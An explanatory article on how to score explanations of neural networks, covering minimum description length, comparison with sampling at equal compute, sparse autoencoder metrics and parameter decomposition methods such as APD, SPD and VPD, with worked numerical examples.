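# Measuring how good an explanation of a neural network is, by description length or by accuracy at equal compute

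## What a score for an explanation measures

An explanation of a neural network is any object from which someone can derive or estimate the network's behaviour, such as a paragraph of text, a diagram of the neurons that matter, a mathematical proof or a string of hints for an algorithm. Researchers score explanations in two main ways. One is to count the bits needed to write down the explanation and specify whatever it leaves unexplained. The other is to predict the network's average behaviour from the explanation and check whether the prediction is at least as accurate as an estimate from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

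In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives one practical reason for wanting a score. Once "explanation" has a formal definition, finding an explanation becomes a search problem, and a computer can work on it with the same step-by-step improvement used to train networks. A score also helps researchers decide when to stop. Without a measure of what remains unexplained, they can study a network forever or quit after the first plausible story.

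Language models can now easily write plausible explanations of a neural network. Takehi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, identified the game a small network plays from the network's raw numbers alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that a language model reading a network this way found real structure, but that several of its claims failed when the researchers checked them against the numbers.

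### Networks and their many explanations

A neural network consists of a list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The simplest kind is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) test MLPs with up to 256 neurons per layer. A network of that width with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) has 327,680 weights.

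Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. A network can do well on some inputs and badly on others, so people usually care about the average loss over an input distribution, which specifies which inputs occur and how often. The same weights can produce quite different behaviour on a different distribution, so a score for an explanation is always relative to some distribution, even when nobody mentions it.

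One behaviour can have many explanations. A lookup table that lists the output for every input is one, and a short algorithm that produces the same outputs is another. There can also be many such algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran each of its circuits (subsets of its neurons and connections) as a separate network, and found 85 that made no errors. Each of these could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total, most of which contradict one another.

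Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. But the number of circuit readings grew as they made the hidden layers wider, and none of their networks had exactly one. The number fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, which suggests that a network with more tasks allows fewer competing explanations. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the readings to one either. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for, since someone who only wants to predict the network can use any of the 45,500.

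### Fidelity, length and compute

A score can count three quantities. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's behaviour, when it takes the network's place or serves to predict it. The XOR experiment used a simple version, the share of inputs on which circuit and network disagree. Length is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation down in some fixed language. Compute is the work of getting an answer out of the explanation, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (Finding the explanation in the first place takes work too, and that cost is easy to leave out.)

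Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, which makes 420 weights. It outputs 1 when inputs 3, 8 and 15 are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Somebody wants to know its average output when all 1,048,576 possible inputs are equally likely, which is one eighth.

| Explanation | Length | Inputs predicted correctly | Work to get an average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves, at 32 bits each | 13,440 bits | 100% | about 880 million FLOPs (run every input) |
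| A lookup table of all outputs | 1,048,576 bits | 100% | about 1 million FLOPs (add up the entries) |
| "The output is always 0" | 1 bit | 87.5% | none |
| "Inputs 3, 8 and 15 must all be 1" | about 10 bits | 100% | 2 FLOPs (½ × ½ × ½) |

The lookup table has perfect fidelity but does poorly on length and compute. "Always 0" is about as short as an explanation can be and needs about as little compute as possible. It is right seven times out of eight, but it misses every case in which the network outputs a 1. The rule about three inputs gets every case right and needs only about nine more bits and two more FLOPs than "Always 0", though this example is very easy.

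The lengths in the table are also slightly too short, because they don't include the bits needed to specify the kind of explanation. There are 1,140 ways to pick three inputs out of 20, so about ten bits are enough to identify one choice, but only if the reader already knows that the explanation will be a choice of three inputs. If all four kinds of explanation are allowed, specifying the kind takes another two bits.

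Nothing in the table measures whether a person could follow the explanation, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat shortness as necessary for interpretability because people can read and remember only a limited amount. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate what the network does. On that view, length still needs a limit, but for reasons unrelated to human memory.

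### Bits, two-part codes and the shortest program

Recording the toss of a fair coin takes one bit. More generally, a code suited to a given set of probabilities uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so likely events get shorter codes than unlikely ones. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* works through a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s, as you would expect from tossing a coin that lands heads one time in five and recording heads as 1.

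A code designed for a fair coin uses one bit per toss, or 10,000 bits in all. A code designed for the biased coin uses 2.32 bits for each head and 0.32 for each tail, so 2,000 heads and 8,000 tails take about 7,219 bits.

To decode the message, the receiver has to know which coin the sender had in mind. Suppose the two agree beforehand on nine possible coins, with a 10% chance of heads, 20%, and so on up to 90%. Naming one of the nine costs log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the whole message now takes about 7,222 bits. This is a two-part code, with the hypothesis first and then the data, encoded with the hypothesis's help. The minimum description length principle (MDL), in its basic form, is the rule to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

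L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data D given the hypothesis. The first term guards against overfitting. One possible hypothesis is just the full list of 10,000 tosses. It brings L(D|H) down to zero, but L(H) is then 10,000 bits and the saving has vanished. A lookup table fails to compress a network's behaviour for the same reason.

The stronger the regularity, the fewer tosses a hypothesis needs to shorten the total description. For the 20% coin, the hypothesis saves 0.28 bits per toss compared with the fair-coin code, which offsets the 3.17 bits needed to state it after about a dozen tosses. For a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, the saving is only 0.03 bits per toss, so this takes about 110 tosses. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) uses this comparison to test for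 bias, counting a coin as biased if its tosses can be encoded in less than one bit each.

Description length works as a score only if everyone fixes the code before looking at the data. Afterwards, as Grünwald points out, it is always possible to design a code in which the observed sequence is "1". A code fixed in advance can shorten at most one in 2^k of all sequences of a given length by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on fair-coin tosses is below one in a million. The same argument applies to a network that has memorised a table of random facts, so almost certainly no explanation of it is much shorter than the table. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* treats the lookup table as a good enough explanation in such cases, but only if nothing else achieves a lower total.

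The weak spot is L(H), because hypotheses have no natural code, and the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Given a hypothesis, the data do have one natural code, with lengths of −log₂ p. Grünwald says that the crude two-part version of MDL gives no clear guidance on which code to use for hypotheses. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys later versions, which handle this with luckiness functions, roughly a declared preference among hypotheses. Someone still has to choose that preference, but the choice is explicit.

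Description length depends on the language used, even when that language is a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. The block 0001 repeated 2,500 times and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. Changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant matters little for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones.

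Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest program for every string. One can show that an explanation is shorter than a rival, but there is no general method for showing that it is the shortest. Kolmogorov complexity is still a lower bound. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that even the best two-part code is at least as long as the shortest single program. Two parts are still useful because they separate the meaningful regularity in the data from the accidental remainder.

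Suzuki and Wang used Kolmogorov complexity to prove a limit on how short a complete explanation of an AI system can be. A complete explanation, in their sense, determines the probability of every output to any desired precision. They add its length to the system's expected log-perplexity, a standard measure of how badly the system predicts the right outputs. Up to small terms, this sum cannot be less than the average complexity of the right output given the input. The sum has the form of a two-part code, with the explanation as hypothesis and the right outputs as data. If the environment is complex and the system is good, a complete explanation has to be long. The theorem does not rule out a short explanation of one average or of one part of the behaviour, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for the application.

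### Sampling as the thing to beat

A score based on compute needs a standard of comparison, and the obvious one is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results to estimate its mean output. If the runs are independent, the expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of a single output (its average squared distance from the true mean) divided by N. This is because the variances of independent outputs add, so the sum of N outputs has N times the variance of one, and dividing that sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N².

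Suppose a model gets 75% of inputs right, and we estimate its accuracy from 10,000 random inputs, scoring each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of a single score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The standard error is the square root of 0.1875 / 10,000, or about 0.43 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will fall between 74.6% and 75.4% about two times in three. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many inputs, or a million. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, which is a large part of why sampling is so hard to improve on as a way to measure accuracy.

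Sampling a larger network does take more compute. A run takes roughly two FLOPs per weight, so the MLP with 327,680 weights needs about 655,000 FLOPs per input and 6.6 billion for 10,000 inputs. An explanation that uses the same 6.6 billion FLOPs has to match the accuracy of those 10,000 samples. Wu and colleagues divide every squared error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N inputs scores exactly 1/N. They count FLOPs instead of seconds because running time depends heavily on the quality of the code. This somewhat favors their own methods, in which operations that make up a small fraction of the FLOPs take most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect that better code would fix this.

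Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. In an example from ARC, an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling alone would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions and knows that they are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

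In 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting, a score in bits with the same two-part form as MDL. In 2025 it shifted its research towards outperforming sampling, partly because this gave it a concrete benchmark for when a method is good enough.

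## Sparse autoencoders scored by loss recovered and by description length

Researchers have scored sparse autoencoders by fidelity and by length, and found that a good score on either can be easy to get. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a short list of features. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers, called activations, for each token from layer to layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still commonly used as a test case, has 768 activations per token at each layer.

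### Rewriting activations as a few features

A single activation rarely means much by itself, because many unrelated kinds of text make it high. A popular hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept its own pattern across all 768 numbers, and that only a few concepts are present at any one token. If so, it should be possible to find the patterns and to list which ones are present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that works as follows:

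1. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset b from the activations x and multiplies the result by a grid of weights, the encoder. This gives one number per feature, and there can be millions of features.
2. It keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets all the others to zero.
3. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each surviving number by its feature's direction, adds up the results and puts the offset back.

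In symbols,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts both grids of weights to make the average squared gap between x and x̂ small. Earlier designs did not fix k, and instead added a penalty on the size of the numbers in z.

This procedure doesn't use the meanings of the features. People label the features afterwards, by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly or by having a language model read them. An autoencoder is only part of an explanation of a network's behaviour. It describes the state at one layer, and someone still has to run the layers before and after it.

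### Loss recovered

To measure fidelity, researchers put x̂ in the place of x, let the rest of the network run, and see how much worse its predictions get. For a language model the loss H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The usual score is loss recovered, which *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a network that plays Othello, defines as

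(H_SAE − H_0) / (H_clean − H_0).

H_clean is the loss of the untouched network, H_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H_0 is the loss when the activations are set to zero. Suppose H_clean is 3.0, H_SAE is 3.3, and H_0 is 12.0. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 3.3) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.7 / 9.0, or 96.7%.

An exact copy of the activations scores 100%, since H_SAE then equals H_clean, but it explains nothing. Fidelity is therefore only informative when something else limits the explanation. Sparsity is the usual limit, but it isn't enough. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active feature could reconstruct everything perfectly by acting as a lookup table, with a feature for every possible activation vector.

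The choice of zero point also inflates the scores. Zeroing a whole layer damages a language model so badly that H_0 is very high, and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the distance. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They preferred to express this result as the amount of pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, which can be estimated because loss falls predictably as pretraining compute increases. By this measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

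The second number is much easier to interpret. Loss falls slowly with compute, so the last few percent of loss recovered correspond to most of the training compute. But calculating it requires the curve of loss against compute for the model family, which outsiders often lack. An exact copy of the activations would also still score 100%.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small. They wrote a simple pattern for each feature (a few tokens in a row, with wildcards) and predicted the feature's value from the pattern alone. They then ran the network on reconstructions made from these predicted values, so copying no longer helped. The patterns explained more of GPT-2's behaviour than a weak baseline that used pairs of adjacent tokens.

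### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if an autoencoder scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, the score can't be evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used three random versions: one replaced all the weights with noise of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and randomised the rest, and the third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise at each token, so that the autoencoder had nothing consistent to find.

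The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, with 32 active per token. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then judged from the explanation alone whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. On the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest model. Loss recovered doesn't help in this comparison, because a random network's loss is very high with or without the autoencoder.

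The features were different, though. In random networks, they mostly responded to one token or a few, such as the word "trainers", at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is already sparse before a network processes it and that random layers preserve this sparsity. They don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, supports that caution. On most of its tests that use labelled data, autoencoders did significantly better on a trained Pythia model than on a random one, although one test favoured the random model. A simple classifier applied directly to the activations identified concepts with 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one.

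Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and some very rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

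They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and held parts of some autoencoders at random values. The table gives results for one design with about 160 active features per token. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession (a score of 0.5 is chance). Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

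| What was random | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions, with some movement allowed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions, fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder, fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations of features scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions could move a little. The trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random baselines "match" the trained autoencoders is too strong.

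The restriction in the second row also leaves a lot of room for learning. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any pattern at right angles to the start. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3, probing fell only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681, so most of the score doesn't depend on finding good directions. The fixed random directions are the cleanest test, and they greatly reduce fidelity and editing performance but hardly reduce probing accuracy. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often track a given concept by chance.

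Even if a sparse autoencoder really does score better on such measures, its features may still not be the right ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that good functional scores don't guarantee reproducible features.

### Counting the bits

Researchers who probed language models had met the same problem earlier. A probe is a classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict either real parts of speech or random tags, with each word in the vocabulary randomly assigned one fixed tag. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% accurate on the random ones, so judging by accuracy would imply that the layer contained more information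 about the random tags than about parts of speech.

Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits it takes to send all the tags to someone who already has the activations. One of their codes has two parts, like the code for the biased coin: first the probe's weights, then the tags encoded using the probe. The real tags took 163 kilobits and the random ones 267. One layer up, the figures were 85 and 470. The probe could memorise the random tags only by using many more weights, which accuracy does not measure. A second code does not send the probe. The sender transmits the tags in blocks, and before each new block both sides retrain the same probe on everything sent so far, so the code is longer when a regularity takes many examples to learn. This code took 173 and 302 kilobits at the lowest layer. Of ten probe designs tested at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags than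 on the real ones, but none gave the random tags a shorter code.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. A sender wants to transmit activations to a receiver, within some tolerance for error. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, the list of active features and their values. If L0 features are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, a token costs at most about

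L0 (B + log₂ D) bits,

because log₂ D bits are enough to name one feature. To choose an autoencoder, they train many with different numbers of features and different sparsity, keep those within the tolerance, and pick the one with the shortest code. They call the result an MDL-SAE.

A published autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 25,000 features with 65 active, so at 7 bits per value a token costs 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision costs 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the other extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and a single active feature. They put its cost at 13,993 bits per token, but this seems to be a slip, multiplying by the 7 bits where the formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shorter code, by a much smaller margin than they report. (The dictionary in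 this example would need about 10^602 entries, and neither figure includes them.)

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, choosing among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The features of very wide, sparse autoencoders looked like whole digits from the training set, and those of narrow, dense ones looked like small fragments. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. The result is appealing, but the autoencoders took pixels as input, not a network's activations, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

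Sparser features often give a shorter description, since every active feature takes bits to encode, but sometimes they give a longer one. Suppose concepts A and B each occur independently on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder with one feature for each has an average of 0.2 active features per token. Splitting them into "A only", "B only" and "both" lowers this to 0.19, so scoring by sparsity alone always favors the split. But if each feature has its own ideal code, the two features take 0.938 bits per token and the three take 0.954. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the three features take only 0.685 bits and become the better description.

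When features form a hierarchy, the number of active features and the description length can also rank codes differently. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. A code with separate features for "bird" and "other animal" averages 0.5 active features and takes 1.62 bits per input. A code that first sends whether there is an animal, and then sends whether it is a bird only if there is one, averages 0.75 active features but needs only 1.5 bits.

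### Who pays for the dictionary

Suppose two autoencoders have the same reconstruction error and use 8 bits per value. One has 16,384 features with 32 active, and the other has 1,048,576 features with 16 active. The formula gives 704 and 448 bits per token. These totals are slightly too high because they include bits for the order of the active features, which doesn't matter. Coding only the set of active features reduces them to about 586 and 404 bits. The larger autoencoder then uses about 182 fewer bits per token, but its dictionary is 64 times larger.

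On GPT-2 small, with 768 numbers per direction at 8 bits each, the smaller dictionary takes about 101 million bits and the larger one 6.4 billion. How much this matters depends on how many tokens share the cost:

| Tokens sharing the dictionary | 16,384 features: total bits per token | 1,048,576 features: total bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 687 | 6,846 |
| 35 million | 589 | 588 |
| 1 billion | 586 | 410 |

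Researchers differ on whether to count the dictionary in the description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in their definition but leave it out in practice, because its size is fixed and, with enough data, the description of the tokens makes up most of the total. In 2023, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues had proposed counting the information in the code and the dictionary together to find the right number of features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that sender and receiver agreed on the dictionary beforehand, so it adds nothing to the description length. *CoSpaDi* (2025), which applies sparse dictionaries to a network's weights, counts every number in the dictionary, because anyone who runs the compressed network has to store it.

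If the description length leaves out the dictionary, a lookup table can again score well. Someone could store a billion activation vectors as a billion features, then identify the right one at each token with 30 bits. That is far below 404 bits, and the reconstruction is perfect. Counting the dictionary adds 6,144 bits per stored vector, so the table takes more bits than sending the activations directly. Scoring on new tokens would also reveal the problem, because the table has no entries for them.

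So the explanation should normally pay for its own dictionary, since the dictionary is where most of what the autoencoder learned is written down. The number of tokens should be the number on which somebody will actually use the explanation, and it has to be fixed before the comparison, or anyone can pick the number that favours their autoencoder. The 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used for training would justify the larger dictionary. A study of a few thousand prompts would not, although such a study could get by with only the entries that its prompts activate. (The compute spent on training is a separate cost, which none of these bit counts include.)

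### What the length depends on

Precision matters because each active feature's value has to be sent. At 32 bits per value instead of 8, the two autoencoders above would need about 1,354 and 788 bits per token, and the larger dictionary would save enough bits to offset its extra size after 11 million tokens instead of 35 million. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the precision by a reasonable rule, rounding the values more and more coarsely until the error starts to exceed the tolerance. For the digits this gave about 5 bits per value.

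The rule should apply to the rival descriptions too. The GPT-2 autoencoder loses 7% of the variance, while direct transmission takes 5,376 bits and gives a nearly exact copy. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this comparison slightly unfair, but the difference in error has a large effect. By a standard result of information theory, a sender who encodes many tokens together and may also lose 7% of the variance never needs more than ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, per activation. That comes to about 1,470 bits per token, against 1,405 for the autoencoder, or roughly 1,100 if the autoencoder doesn't code the order of its features. So most of the apparent fourfold compression came from accepting errors.

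The coding scheme can reverse a ranking. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) encodes each active feature as an index and a value, as in the formula. CoSpaDi instead stores one bit for every dictionary entry to mark whether it is used, which is sensible when a large share of the entries is in use. With CoSpaDi's scheme, the autoencoder with 16,384 features would need 16,640 bits per token, and the one with 1,048,576 features would need over a million.

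The argument about splitting A and B also depends on the code, because it assumes that each feature is coded separately. Coding all the features together would give exactly the same description length with or without the split, since both versions distinguish the same four situations. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate codes on the grounds that people need to understand features one at a time, but that is a claim about readers and does not follow from the principle of minimum description length.

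A more serious worry is that a description could be short but meaningless. A fixed random dictionary is an extreme case, since a computer can regenerate all of it from a short seed. In the Gemma experiment, sending the seed instead of the dictionary would save about 1.4 billion bits at 8 bits per number. The formula assigns the random and trained autoencoders the same number of bits per token, because they have the same number of features and the same sparsity. But the random one leaves more error. Completely random directions explained 43% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained autoencoder, and sending the extra error would take very roughly 2,200 bits per token. On that estimate, the trained dictionary saves more bits than it takes to send after about 600,000 tokens. A two-part score that includes both the dictionary and the leftover error can therefore distinguish a learned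 dictionary from a random one.

It doesn't show whether a feature stands for one concept. Mencattini and colleagues study a small model with three concepts, A, B and C, and room for only two features, both of which may be active at once. The features can represent A and B and ignore C, or represent A and merge B with C. Merging gives a smaller error whenever B occurs with C more often than without it. If "doctor" and "hospital" usually appear together, one feature can represent both with little error, but a person who labels it "doctor" will sometimes be wrong.

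They prove a general theorem that requiring one concept per feature can never improve the best available combination of sparsity and error. The same is true of any added requirement, so how much worse the combination gets is more interesting. They can calculate that only under strong assumptions, such as concepts being at right angles to each other.

They also used the theorem to check nine scores from SAEBench on autoencoders for Gemma. They argue that a score that measures how mixed the features are should generally show more mixing when one autoencoder has both fewer active features and less error than another. The score based on automatic explanations showed less mixing in 89% of such pairs, and none of the nine clearly passed. But a score could fail this check and still measure mixing correctly, because the theorem is about the least mixed autoencoder possible at each level of sparsity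 and error, and the ones people actually train may be far from it.

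## Splitting a network's weights into the shortest description

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights, rather than its activations as a sparse autoencoder does. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, in the hope that a few simple components are enough on any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind, with the stated aim of minimising "mechanistic description length", the number of bits needed to describe the parts of the network used on a given input.

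### From three requirements to a code length

Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

- The components must add up to the network's weights. (They call this faithfulness, but it concerns the weights, whereas fidelity concerns behaviour.)
- As few components as possible should be needed on each input.
- Each component should be simple, which means that it has low rank and spans few layers.

A grid of weights has rank one if it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. A rank-one grid responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. The rank of any other grid is the smallest number of rank-one grids that add up to it.

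Suppose there are C rank-one components, and stating how much one of them contributes to an output takes α bits. As with an autoencoder's features, listing only the active components takes log₂ C + α bits for each. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per contribution, that is 18 bits per active component. Stating all 1,024 contributions would take 8,192 bits, so the list is shorter when at most 455 components are active.

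A component of higher rank is a bundle of rank-one pieces that share a name, so it costs log₂ C + α × rank. Adding this up over the active components gives

L(x) = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (their total rank).

The first term represents the requirement that the components be few, and the second that they be simple. A separate penalty on the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components represents the remaining requirement.

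The formula also determines when to merge two components. Two rank-one pieces that always occur together take 36 bits to describe under separate names and 26 under a shared one. But the merged component takes 26 bits even when only one piece is needed, and that piece alone would take 18. If the pieces are equally common, merging shortens the total once each occurs on more than about 62% of the inputs where the other does. α controls how finely the method divides the network, from a single component when α is zero to components that all have rank one when α is very large. Braun and colleagues treat it as a setting to choose.

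Training can't minimise this formula directly, because counts and ranks don't change smoothly. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method in the paper, uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the k components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the output by themselves. It replaces rank with a smooth penalty. The researcher chooses k beforehand, which fixes the average number of active components, even though minimising the code length is supposed to minimise that number.

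### Toy networks with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they thought they knew the right components. One network compresses 5 inputs into 2 dimensions and then reconstructs them, and a larger version compresses 40 into 10. Both should split into one component per input. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger one, but the components were about 11% and 7% too small, respectively.

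Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues deleted half of the components but kept the relevant ones, the output usually changed little. But some components also partly computed a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

### Deleting what should not matter

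Components can add up to a network's weights and still be meaningless. For example, a network with a single weight of 3 and two possible inputs, A and B, could be split into a component of 3 for A, another 3 for B, and a leftover component of −3. These add up to 3, and on each input one component alone gives the right output. Braun and colleagues point out that, more generally, any collection of unrelated specialist networks can be made to sum to the original weights by adding one leftover component. In the extreme case, every training example has its own component, and the decomposition is a lookup table.

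As a safeguard, they define "inactive" more strictly. Removing the inactive components in any combination, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. The example fails this test on input A, because removing the −3 while keeping B's component gives a weight of 6.

APD only estimates whether this condition holds. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built a version of the test into training. Their method, SPD, splits each grid of weights into rank-one subcomponents and then repeats these steps:

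1. A small trained predictor gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 can end up at any strength.
3. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictor to keep the output unchanged, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

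SPD no longer needs k. On the two squeezing networks, it matched the directions to three decimal places and the sizes to within about 1%.

SPD also contradicted one of APD's results. In the network with 100 functions, APD had split the weights into the neurons into 100 pieces, and the weights out of them into another 100. SPD also produced 100 pieces for the incoming weights, but for the outgoing weights it produced a single block of rank 50 that is active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the block correct and attribute APD's result to a badly chosen k. They also say they were originally unsure of the right answer for the outgoing weights, so this part of the test had no known answer to check against.

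Code length doesn't settle the question either. When one function is in use, APD's split needs only a single rank-one piece of the outgoing weights, while describing the block takes 50α. The split therefore gives a much shorter description, and the only reason to reject it is that it fails the ablation test, because the other 99 pieces can't be removed freely.

Random ablation is a weak form of that test, because small errors cancel. Suppose 10,000 supposedly inactive components each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Keeping a random half typically shifts the output by about 0.5, but keeping only those that push it up shifts it by 50. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that after training with random ablation alone, a deliberate search could identify combinations that made the reconstruction worse than random. VPD,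 their successor to SPD, therefore also trains against the most damaging combinations that a gradient-based search can find.

### A whole language model

Earlier work had applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer language model. The model has 67 million weights, 28 million of them in those matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 ended up in use, with an average of 205 active per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents are kept. The last column expresses each loss as a share of the model's own pretraining, much as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4.

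| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with the less important ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Recovering 12% while replacing every layer at once looks good next to the GPT-4 autoencoder, which recovered 10% while replacing a single layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison. The score in the last row is also easy to inflate. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, training directly on that condition gives almost perfect reconstruction without capturing any more of the network's computation.

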